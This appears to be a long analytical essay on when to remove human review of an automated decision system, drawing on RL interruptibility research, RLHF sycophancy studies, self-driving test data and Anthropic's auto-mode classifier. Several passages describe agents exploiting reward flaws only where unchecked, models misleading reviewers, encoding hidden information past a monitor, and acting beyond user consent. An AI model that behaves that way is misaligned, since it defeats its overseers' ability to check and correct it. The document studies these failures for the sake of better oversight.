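Q-learning takes the maximum over every action the agent could take next. In Sarsa, *a*′ is the action that actually came next, even if a person forced it. If we count only one box and set *γ* to 1, Q-learning values the trip outside at 1, because carrying the box is the best thing the robot can do there, even if somebody stopped it this time. The robot therefore goes outside. Sarsa averages the successful trips with the interrupted ones and gets 0.5, so a robot trained with it stays in.

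Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. They also found that Sarsa can be fixed by calculating its target with the action the agent would have chosen instead of the one the person forced. The proofs assume a finite number of situations, each of which the agent can reach from any other. The agent must also keep trying every action, so some interruptions must be randomly skipped early in training. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the result extends to policy search, which adjusts a policy directly and is the kind of method Cursor used to train Tab.

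The insurer's records would also have to show that the officer replaced the system's action with another. If the records show only that the system paid a claim and earned nothing, even Q-learning will lower the score for paying. The insurer would have to keep the vetoed claims in the data too, since Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting them is likely to introduce a bias of its own. Composer's failed tool calls show how that can happen.

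The system also needs a correct reward that doesn't depend on vetoes, such as an auditor's verdict. If the veto is the penalty, the system's task is to avoid vetoes, and Q-learning will learn to do that like any other method.

### Which methods respond to a supervisor

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this work to supervisors who inspect an agent's whole policy before deciding whether to let it act. In their main test, an agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or for real. Completing the task honestly earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns one point more in either setting. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent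 loses 3 points.

The researchers trained four kinds of agent 100 times each, and each kind learned the same policy in all 100 runs. The last row of the table shows a policy that none of them learned, included for comparison.

| Learning method | Setting it chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Points in the chosen setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −3 |
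| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes honestly | Exploits | 3 |
| Honest policy | Reality | Completes honestly | Completes honestly | 2 |

Q-learning scores each action as if the agent will get to carry it out, so the agent keeps trying to exploit the flaw and the supervisor keeps stopping it. Virtual Sarsa, which uses Orseau and Armstrong's repair, behaves the same way. Empirical Sarsa learns from what happens next, so it takes account of interruptions later in the task but ignores any change to its current action. It therefore avoids the setting where the supervisor steps in, and it exploits the flaw in the setting where the supervisor doesn't. Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward, so they favor a policy that behaves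 well only where the supervisor checks, because that policy earns the most.

A manager who judged these agents by how often the supervisor stopped them would reject Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, and approve the two that had learned to exploit the flaw without being stopped. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable, although they earn less reward, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious. Similarly, a claims system that ignored vetoes would annoy the officer by repeatedly proposing the same bad payments, but her veto record would accurately reflect the system's faults.

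Ignoring interventions can also be a weakness. In another test, an agent could collect a small reward by drinking whisky, which then made its movements erratic. Agents trained with the methods that ignored the supervisor also ignored the whisky's effects, and drank it. All these tests used tiny artificial worlds, so they show the behaviour each method tends towards but give little evidence of how quickly a large system would develop it.

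### Approval without correctness

Language models usually learn from people's approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Engineers train a reward model to predict which answers people will approve of, then train the language model to score well with it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this made answers better or only more convincing. The models in the study answered questions about long passages and wrote short programs. For the programs, the researchers replaced the reward model with two simple tests, to imitate how people check code.

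Thirty-five people then judged the answers, with up to three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with up to ten minutes for each. Both groups were paid more for correct judgements. Approval rose in all three experiments, but the share of correct answers barely changed.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
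|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first experiment, the student reviewers' catch rate therefore fell from 59% to 35%. They spent slightly longer on each program after the system's training than before (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so tiredness or laziness doesn't explain the drop.

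Later work has weakened this evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never saw the passages. A model trained under these conditions can't learn to answer correctly, so it can improve its score only by sounding correct. The critics repeated the general-preference experiment with full passages, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model was gaming the reward.

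They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, and they accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their result suggests that this incentive matters most when the system lacks the facts it needs and the reviewer can't check them, as with some insurance claims. If the traveller's old medical records are not in the file, neither the system nor the officer can tell whether physiotherapy was for a new injury, so a system under pressure to avoid vetoes can only make its payment look more reasonable.

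According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), training on approval will increase sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, when agreeable answers are more common among the model's highest-scoring answers than among its answers in general. Suppose 20% of the claims system's notes echo the officer's known opinions, but 40% of the notes she scores highest do. Training towards high scores will then produce more echoes, even if most of the highest-scoring notes are honest.

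Something like this happened to ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it after three days. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the influence of its main reward. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* adds that some testers thought the model seemed slightly off before the launch, but that OpenAI went ahead because users in a trial had rated it well.

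OpenAI had trained the model on users' approval and then relied partly on users' approval to decide whether to release it. An insurer would make the same mistake if it trained its system to avoid the officer's vetoes and then treated a low veto rate as evidence that it could remove her.

### Rewarding what the reviewer can foresee

One proposed remedy changes what the system gets credit for. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, so a system can learn to make an early decision that causes a later one to pass review. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, cut that connection. Their method trains the system to choose the action with the highest value of

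*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate, made at the time, of how useful the action will be later. Rewards from later steps don't count. The system can still follow a long plan, but it learns only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance.

In a test with artificial loan applications, a language model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten version to accept or reject it. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers made the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model almost never set off the monitor, yet it scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality. Its performance dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality,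 because it had learned to pass that information along indirectly. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without the information, and changing the nationality made no difference.

In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still passed the information along indirectly. The penalty did not teach the model to avoid mentioning nationality, and the researchers suspect that it was already disinclined to do so before training. So a lack of flags from a monitor can be poor evidence of good behavior even if nobody has trained the system to avoid being flagged.

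For the skier's nine medical bills, the officer would score the first payment by whether it seems sensible given what she knows that day, so the system would get no credit if that payment later made the ninth look routine. She would have to ignore how the claim turned out, because in the loan test the model went back to using nationality when the approval score came from running the next step and looking at the result. MONA therefore gives up the scores for finished claims that Q-OIL could learn from. That tradeoff is poor if an auditor can judge finished claims reliably, but better if the system can influence how they look.

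MONA also doesn't prevent a misleading note attached to a single payment, because the system benefits immediately when the officer believes it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining MONA with better ways of checking individual actions. They add that MONA may prevent a system from learning good strategies that people don't understand, and they don't recommend it for the systems available when they wrote.

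*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) replaces the overseer's approval with the predictions of two trained models, one for intended behaviour and one for exploits. This would save human effort, but the method's safety would then depend on how accurate the predictions are.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a remedy for misleading single answers. During training, each task carries a label stating how easily the evaluator can be swayed. The engineer then deploys the system with the label for a strict evaluator, hoping it will behave as if it faced one. In one experiment, a model checks simple sums and earns extra reward for agreeing with the user, and the label determines how much extra. An insurer would find its labels harder to set, because it would first have to measure how easily each kind of claim sways each officer.

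### When the system can tell who is checking

A policy can treat reviewed and unreviewed cases differently only if something in its inputs distinguishes them. This may be an explicit field, such as "sent for review", or an indirect clue, such as an amount above the limit at which the officer starts reading carefully. If penalties occur only in the cases she reads, training affects the system's behaviour much more in those cases than in the rest. The system can end up applying a different standard to each group, even if nobody intended this and the system isn't trying to deceive anyone.

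There is recent evidence that models respond to such clues. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that the model can sometimes tell whether its environment is simulated or real, and that it behaves differently in training than in real use. He says it may try tricks in a simulation to earn a better reward.

This remark was made in an interview, without figures, and concerns simulated computers rather than human reviewers. The model also behaved worse in the test than in real use, whereas the insurer would worry about a model that behaves better in the test. But the remark shows that a model's record in one setting may poorly predict its behavior in another if the model can tell the two apart.

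The handover can also change what the system learns next. Suppose the insurer keeps training the system afterwards but replaces the penalty for vetoes with a penalty for complaints. The officer mostly stopped wrong payments, but claimants mostly complain about wrong refusals. A system that had learned to refuse doubtful claims would gradually learn to pay them, so its record in veto mode wouldn't predict its later decisions. The insurer can prevent this by stopping training at the handover. But if the system has already learned one standard for claims the officer reviews and another for claims she doesn't, it will keep both. If the "sent for review" field goes blank on the day she leaves, the system will apply the second standard to every claim.

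### Systems that only imitate

A system trained only on the decisions the officer made by herself isn't rewarded for passing review, so it is much less likely to learn to write convincing notes or to act where she doesn't look. This is a good argument for building the first version by behaviour cloning in shadow mode.

Wen and colleagues' experiments offer some support. Their models first learned to imitate human answers, and reviewers accepted fewer of the wrong answers at that stage than after training on approval. The imitators also made up evidence, but it was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, so reviewers caught it more easily. They weren't necessarily good at the task either. Chandna and his co-authors found that one of them answered "B" 88.5% of the time.

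A system trained to imitate a person also copies whatever that person learned from being reviewed. If the officer's manager audits her payments but not her refusals, she may have become quick to refuse doubtful claims, and the system will do the same.

Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* suggests imitation as an alternative if systems trained on approval find unintended ways to win it. It adds that imitation is hard to use where a machine could outperform people or would have to do the job very differently. Imitation suits small insurance claims well, since the officer already does the job. But the insurer will probably want to improve on her decisions, and the usual ways of doing so bring back the incentive to win approval in unintended ways.

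RIFT is a compromise that penalises vetoes but keeps the system close to a clone. The clone's influence is limited, though. When Pronovost and colleagues had the supervisor object to situations that the expert itself passed through, RIFT completed the task in ways that neither the expert nor the original policy had used. The task was landing a simulated craft, so the researchers could confirm the success by measuring whether it landed. An insurer would find it harder to tell whether a system had improved at handling claims or at avoiding vetoes.

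An engineer can also accidentally reward a system for passing review. Suppose the system makes 1,000 decisions, the officer vetoes 30, and the engineer trains the next version to imitate the other 970. Because the vetoed decisions are left out, this imitation has much the same effect as giving the system a point for each decision that passes.

Choosing between finished systems can do this too, the way evolution strategies do. Suppose the insurer trains two clones on the officer's unaided decisions and tries each for a week in veto mode. The first makes 50 mistakes, of which she catches 60%, so she vetoes 30 decisions. The second makes 60 mistakes, which happen to be harder to spot. She catches 40% of them, so she vetoes 24. If her manager keeps the clone with fewer vetoes, 36 bad decisions will take effect each week instead of 20.

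## Self-driving cars: test drivers and disengagement rates

Developers of self-driving cars have taken systems through these stages in public for longer than anyone else. The software learns partly from recordings of human driving. It then drives on ordinary roads in veto mode, with a test driver who can take over at any moment. Eventually the company removes the driver. The counterpart of a veto is a disengagement, in which the driver or the system ends automated driving. California required companies to report their disengagements for more than a decade, then ended the requirement in April 2026.

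### What the reports counted

The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new rules says the old rule covered any deactivation of autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones. A driver who took over as a precaution near roadworks therefore added as much to the disengagement total as one who braked to avoid hitting a child.

Two companies with identical software could report very different disengagement rates, partly because they tested on different roads. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official report on a fatal crash in Arizona, describes an Uber test car that could drive itself only on routes Uber had mapped and handed back control when it left them. A company whose routes stayed inside the map would have had none of those disengagements.

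The disengagement rate also depended on what companies told their drivers. Uber expected its drivers to step in only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the software misidentified something. A company that told its drivers to take over whenever they felt uneasy would have reported more disengagements, though its tests would probably have been safer. Publishing the figures may have rewarded companies for giving the riskier instruction.

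The old rule was also narrower than the DMV's summary suggests. It covered a driver's takeover only when safe operation required one, so each company had to judge which takeovers had been necessary. If one company reported a takeover every 1,000 miles and another every 20,000, the second might have had better software, emptier roads, drivers who were slower to take over, or a narrower view of which takeovers were necessary.

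A more useful figure is the number of takeovers that prevented a crash. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study by Kalra and Paddock (2016), explains that developers can analyse a takeover to estimate what the car would have done by itself. By April 2016, Google's test drivers had prevented its cars from causing 13 accidents, according to Fortune (2016). The cars had been in 11 crashes between 2009 and 2015, so without the drivers the total might have roughly doubled.

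The DMV's draft rules of April 2025 kept the disengagement reports. Manufacturers objected that drivers often take over for routine reasons, and the DMV agreed that other measures were more relevant to safety. Under the final rules, a company testing with a driver must report monthly any takeover in response to a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. A company testing without a driver must report any instance of a car getting stuck. Both report their mileage and any hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. Sensors record hard braking regardless of the driver's judgment, which should make companies easier to compare, but hard braking is sometimes the right response, such as when a child is in the road.

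### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to go to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. In 2013 there were 1.09 road deaths in the United States for every 100 million miles driven. If the cars have no fatal crashes at all, the required distance is

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

Here *C* is the required confidence, 0.95, and *R* is the probability of driving a mile without a death, which is 1 − 0.0000000109 at the human rate. Dividing −3.00 by −0.0000000109 gives 275 million miles. This is the rule of three, with miles in place of claims. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

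Showing that the cars are better than people takes much longer, because a modest improvement is hard to tell from luck. The last column of the table gives the distance needed for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement.

| Human record per 100 million miles | Miles without one, to show a rate no worse | Miles to show a rate 20% better |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 11 billion |
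| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Takeovers are far more common than deaths, but their rate doesn't show how deadly a car would be without its test driver. Suppose test drivers take over once every 10,000 miles. Human drivers have about one death every 92 million miles, and over that distance the test drivers would take over about 9,200 times. If one of those takeovers prevented a death, the car on its own would be about as deadly as a human driver, but if nine did, it would be nine times as deadly with the same takeover rate.

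Replaying the takeovers doesn't reliably show how often the car would kill someone without a test driver either. After a million miles the company has 100 takeovers, and its engineers might find that none of them prevented a death. The true share that prevent one could still be as high as 3%, which would mean 300 deaths per 100 million miles without the driver. A software update that halved the takeovers by handling roadworks better might not make the car any safer around pedestrians at night.

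All of this assumes that the driver notices the danger.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, reconstructed what the system had detected.

| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path or response |
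|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately moving along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's path | Plan to steer around it |
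| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alert to the driver, plan to slow gradually |

The sensors detected her in time. But the software discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed its classification of her, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its drivers to expect them.

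Uber had added the one-second delay to avoid violent braking for false alarms. The delay gave the driver a chance to take over, but the car didn't alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether, which was no longer possible. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, its braking avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three.

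The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to react.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and found that Uber had neither adequately recognised the risk nor developed effective measures against it. She had covered the same route 73 times with the system driving. Some months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people in each car to one. A camera pointed at the driver, and although supervisors rarely watched the recordings, they caught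 18 operators breaking the rule against phones between April 2017 and February 2018. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. She had no reprimands, and had earned a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

The NTSB adds that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. In the flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues, detection depended on how steady the automation was rather than how reliable it was, but a car that has driven the same loop without trouble for weeks is likely to seem both steady and reliable.

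A simple count of disengagements leaves out how the last two of the trip differed. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned the driver that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. The last came when she turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman. Even if the driver had taken over in time to save the woman, California's new measure might not have counted it, because the car recorded no sensor or system failure during the trip.

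### Removing the driver

On 2 April 2018, two weeks after the crash, California first allowed companies to test and deploy cars without a driver, according to a California State Assembly background paper (2026). Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, as Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

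Waymo's main public argument is its crash record. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the company's claim that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, gives the distance as 271 million driverless miles. If those 841 crashes are an 82% reduction, Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026, a difference far too large to be due to chance. There is less evidence on deaths. By Kalra and Paddock's calculation, 271 million miles would be slightly too few to show that the cars have a lower death rate than human drivers, even if nobody had died.

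The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an outside body funded by American insurers, compared about 50 million Waymo miles with human driving. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

These comparisons depend on which miles they include. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception, and Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. According to Hubbard, nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. Comparing injuries per mile therefore favors Waymo unless analysts adjust for the empty cars, because a human-driven car always has someone inside who could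 be hurt. Empty cars seem unlikely to explain a gap of 82%, though, since people outside them can still be hurt.

Waymo drove all 271 million of those miles after removing the driver, so they are a good reason to keep the driver out but can't have justified the first trip without one. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) gives the argument that putting cars on the road before they are proven safe may improve them faster and so save more lives overall. It also warns that a public backlash after an early crash could stop the industry.

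Tesla promotes its Full Self-Driving software as having nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, by the critic who writes as Motorhead (2026). In most Teslas, the software requires a driver who is ready to take over, so the figure measures the software and the driver together. If every major collision started with a software mistake, and drivers caught 95% of the mistakes that would otherwise cause one, removing the drivers would multiply the collisions by 20. A car that had been nine times safer than a human driver would then be about twice as dangerous as one.

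Tesla's driverless record is still short. Its Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi, was in eight crashes in the two months after its service launched (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four of the crashes happened in driverless service at about 5 mph or less, while the two with reported injuries happened at higher speeds in tests with a driver on board.

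A count of eight means little without the mileage. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but its crash rate per mile fell. Motorhead finds that Tesla's crashes have been rising faster than its miles, in cars with and without drivers. Some of the rise for supervised cars may be due to harder driving, since the share of miles away from highways grew from 36% to 42% in a year.

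### Safety cases and simulation

Before a company removes the driver, it needs evidence of safety that doesn't depend on driverless miles. California now requires a company applying for a driverless testing permit to describe its safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that the car is safe enough, with evidence for each part of the argument. The description must cover what happens when a component fails, whether the car drives safely when nothing has failed, risks specific to machine learning, protection against hacking, and how the company runs its fleet.

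A safety case can reveal gaps that counting miles or takeovers would not. If Uber had been required to explain how its car would handle a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, it would have had to admit that the software made no provision for one. It would also have had to name the driver as the safeguard and explain how it knew that she was watching.

But the company writes its own safety case, and an omission can go unnoticed if nobody outside the company asks about it. The DMV can consult independent experts, but it doesn't require companies to submit all their supporting evidence, and it recognises that no single standard exists. It also dropped a proposal to require companies to report important changes to their safety case within ten business days, though it can request an up-to-date description.

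Simulation lets engineers try thousands of dangerous situations without hurting anyone. After the Tempe crash, Uber reran the events with newer software, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. That is encouraging, but the engineers already knew what had gone wrong. A team that hasn't thought of people crossing between junctions may leave them out of both the software and the simulation. Simulated sensors can also perform better than real ones, and Volvo's simulations assumed ideal sensors. A British research centre checked Volvo's result on a closed course with a moving dummy and a bicycle, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

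Takeovers are probably more useful as material for these methods than as a score. Each one gives engineers a real situation to replay, with variations in speed, lighting and the other road users' behaviour. Test mileage can serve the same purpose. TTNews' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that companies developing driverless heavy trucks must complete up to 500,000 test miles and submit a safety case. Driving that far can reveal many ordinary faults, but even with no deaths it would not rule out a rate of up to 600 deaths per 100 million miles, about 550 times the human average.

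Driverless crash records are therefore the strongest of these grounds for removing the test driver, but a company does not yet have them when it first makes that decision. It has to combine a safety case with simulation and physical tests, then start with a few cars on roads it knows well.

### Remote staff

A driverless car may still have people helping it from an office. California distinguishes between a remote assistant, who gives guidance while the car keeps control, and a remote driver, who can do some or all of the driving. Remote drivers, like test drivers, need a permit and a driving record free of disqualifying violations. The DMV planned to require permits for assistants too, but dropped the idea after manufacturers objected.

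A remote assistant who waits for the car to request help doesn't replace the veto, because the car must first detect that it needs help. In Tempe, the system detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, which would have been too late to request help.

Remote drivers can also make mistakes. Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* in July that Tesla had filed a federal crash report formally classed as a remote operator collision. Motorhead counts five interventions by remote operators in later federal reports, and argues that they cast doubt on Tesla's claim that its robotaxis drive themselves. A company that reports driverless miles should at least also report how often a remote operator took part in the driving.

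### From cars to claims

The travel insurer can use some of this directly. For each veto, it can ask an auditor what would have happened if the payment had gone out, to separate the vetoes that prevented a wrong payment from those that were only precautions.

An insurer would find it harder to produce an equivalent of Waymo's crash record. A crash leaves damage, sensor recordings and often a witness, so the company and the state can still count crashes when the car has no human driver. The human benchmark is imperfect, as Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that official figures miss a quarter of injuries and 60% of crashes. But many of a claims system's mistakes never come to light, so the insurer could run it alone for years, receive few complaints, and not know whether it was doing better than the officer.

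Reviewing insurance claims does allow more time than driving. Nobody could have paused the car in Tempe for a colleague to check, but the insurer can hold a doubtful hospital bill for another week while somebody calls the hospital.

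## Deciding when to remove the veto, and checking afterwards

The insurer's manager needs a rule for when to remove the officer's veto, and a way to check afterwards whether removing it was a mistake. A rule based only on the officer's vetoes has the same weaknesses as the veto rate, so the manager also needs evidence that doesn't depend on how closely the officer was paying attention.

### Promotion by correction rate

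Weber and Taneja's promotion rule is precise enough to test on paper. If *ρ*(*t*) is the share of the system's outputs that a person corrected in review period *t*, the system can move up a tier only if

*ρ*(*t*) < *ρ*(*t* − 3) and *ρ*(*t*) ≤ *τ*

where *τ* is the fixed ceiling. The system must also satisfy the automatic scorer, if there is one, and a person must authorise the move.

An officer who is getting tired can satisfy both parts of the formula. Suppose each review period is a week of 1,000 claims, the ceiling is 2%, and the system makes 50 mistakes every week.

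| Week | Mistakes | Catch rate | Vetoes | Mistakes that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 50 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 50 | 40% | 20 | 30 |
| 4 | 50 | 30% | 15 | 35 |

In week 4 the correction rate is 1.5%, which is under the ceiling and half the week 1 rate. But the system is no better, and 15 more mistakes a week now reach claimants.

The same rule can hold back a system that is ready for promotion. If the officer has never had to correct its handling of late suitcases, the first condition requires zero to be less than zero, so the system can never be promoted. If she corrects two suitcase claims a week on average and the rate is steady, the system has about a 40% chance of meeting that condition by luck in any week, and a 78% chance of meeting it at least once in three weeks. Once the rate is very low, requiring a minimum number of cases would make more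 sense than requiring improvement.

The scorer could help, because software doesn't get tired, but that depends on how the engineers build it. Weber and Taneja suggest ranking drafts with scorers such as a reward model or a measure of similarity to examples that people have approved. If the officer has been approving forged receipts, either of these could score them highly. The insurer should validate its scorer against claims that an auditor has investigated.

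Authorisation makes somebody answerable for the handover, but it adds little information if the manager looks only at the correction rate. The formula also leaves out the seeded errors that Weber and Taneja recommend. If the insurer required officers to pass a seeded-error test, catching only 30% of the errors in week 4 would block the promotion. We don't know how often the rule promotes the wrong system, because their trial never used it.

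The system drops a tier automatically, without authorisation, if its correction rate rises above a second threshold or its inputs become too unfamiliar. It must then qualify again from the start. It makes sense for demotion to be easier than promotion, because an unnecessary demotion mostly wastes the officer's time, while an unnecessary promotion can harm claimants.

But in the top tier a person steps in only for exceptions, so there may be hardly any corrections to count. If the officer opens ten of 1,000 claims, she can correct at most 1% of the total, so her corrections couldn't reach a demotion threshold of 3% even if all 1,000 decisions were wrong. The insurer would have to choose the claims she examines at random and calculate the share of those that she corrects.

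### A gateway that predicts approval

The boundary between acting and asking can also be learned. Ou (2026), in *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning*, describes a gateway, a separate program that checks each action a system proposes. The gateway estimates the probability that the supervisor would approve action *x* in its context, using

*P* = Φ(*f*(*x*))

where *f*(*x*) is how acceptable she finds the action and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as in Korkmaz and Bıyık's formula. If the estimate is above an upper threshold, the gateway allows the action. If it is below a lower threshold, the gateway blocks the action. Anywhere in between, it asks her.

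The gateway learns *f* from the officer's past answers with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that assumes similar inputs have similar values and tracks the uncertainty of each estimate. If she approves an €80 payment for a late suitcase, the gateway's estimate for a €90 one becomes more certain, but it learns almost nothing about hospital bills. A new kind of action falls in the middle region, so the gateway asks her. It gives recent answers more weight than old ones.

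Ou tested the gateway in simulation, with a formula in place of the supervisor. A software agent used 18 tools in 1,500 decisions, and Ou repeated the run six times. After the learning phase, the gateway decided 68% of actions without asking, and 97.3% of those decisions were correct. A version that learned about each tool separately, without sharing evidence between similar actions, decided every action without asking, but only 69% of its decisions were correct.

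Another of Ou's results counts against the design. With the same number of questions, asking about random actions gave 78.4% accuracy, compared with 76.5% for asking only about uncertain ones. The difference is small and varied between runs, but random questions also did at least as well when the supervisor's preferences never changed. Ou's explanation is that once the gateway is confident about a kind of action, it stops asking about it, so it gets no answers that could show it was wrong or that something has changed.

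For example, suppose the gateway learns that the officer nearly always approves baggage payments under €200. A gang then starts sending in forged receipts for €150. The gateway allows every payment without referring it to her, and her answers about other claims don't correct this. Occasionally sending her a small baggage claim chosen at random would at least give her a chance to notice.

Ou's gateway also predicts approval rather than quality. If the officer has never recognised a forgery, the gateway will correctly predict that she would approve the next one. The 97.3% measures agreement with the simulated supervisor's preferences and doesn't measure whether those preferences were good. Giving recent answers more weight could even do harm. Ou expects supervisors to become more permissive as they learn to trust the system, and the gateway is meant to adjust to this. But an officer who approves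 more because she is tired would produce the same data, and the gateway would then ask her less often.

### A machine as the reviewer

Another option is to give the veto to a second machine, as Saunders and colleagues did with their blocker for Atari games. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes a version for software work. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. Edits to files inside the user's project, which the user can inspect and undo later, also go ahead unchecked. A model called the classifier reviews the rest, including most commands, before they run.

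The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews it again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' assistants and on 52 real cases in which the assistant had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| Version | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
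|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second look removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through more than twice as many bad actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to the assistant overwriting the project's history.

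The classifier sees the user's messages and the assistant's actions, but Anthropic removed the assistant's explanations so that they couldn't persuade the classifier to approve an action. The insurer could guard against persuasive notes in the same way, by giving a second model the claim file and the proposed payment without the note. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Anthropic's assistant stops and a person decides.

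Anthropic reports that in its experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. It caught 800 that the testers approved and missed only six that they caught, so adding their review to the classifier would have stopped hardly any more. But a careful reviewer who knows the project may do much better than those testers, and the real overeager actions were harder to judge than the planted ones. Anthropic calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" where the stakes are high. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an outside test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a miss rate well above 17%, partly because the classifier doesn't check file edits.

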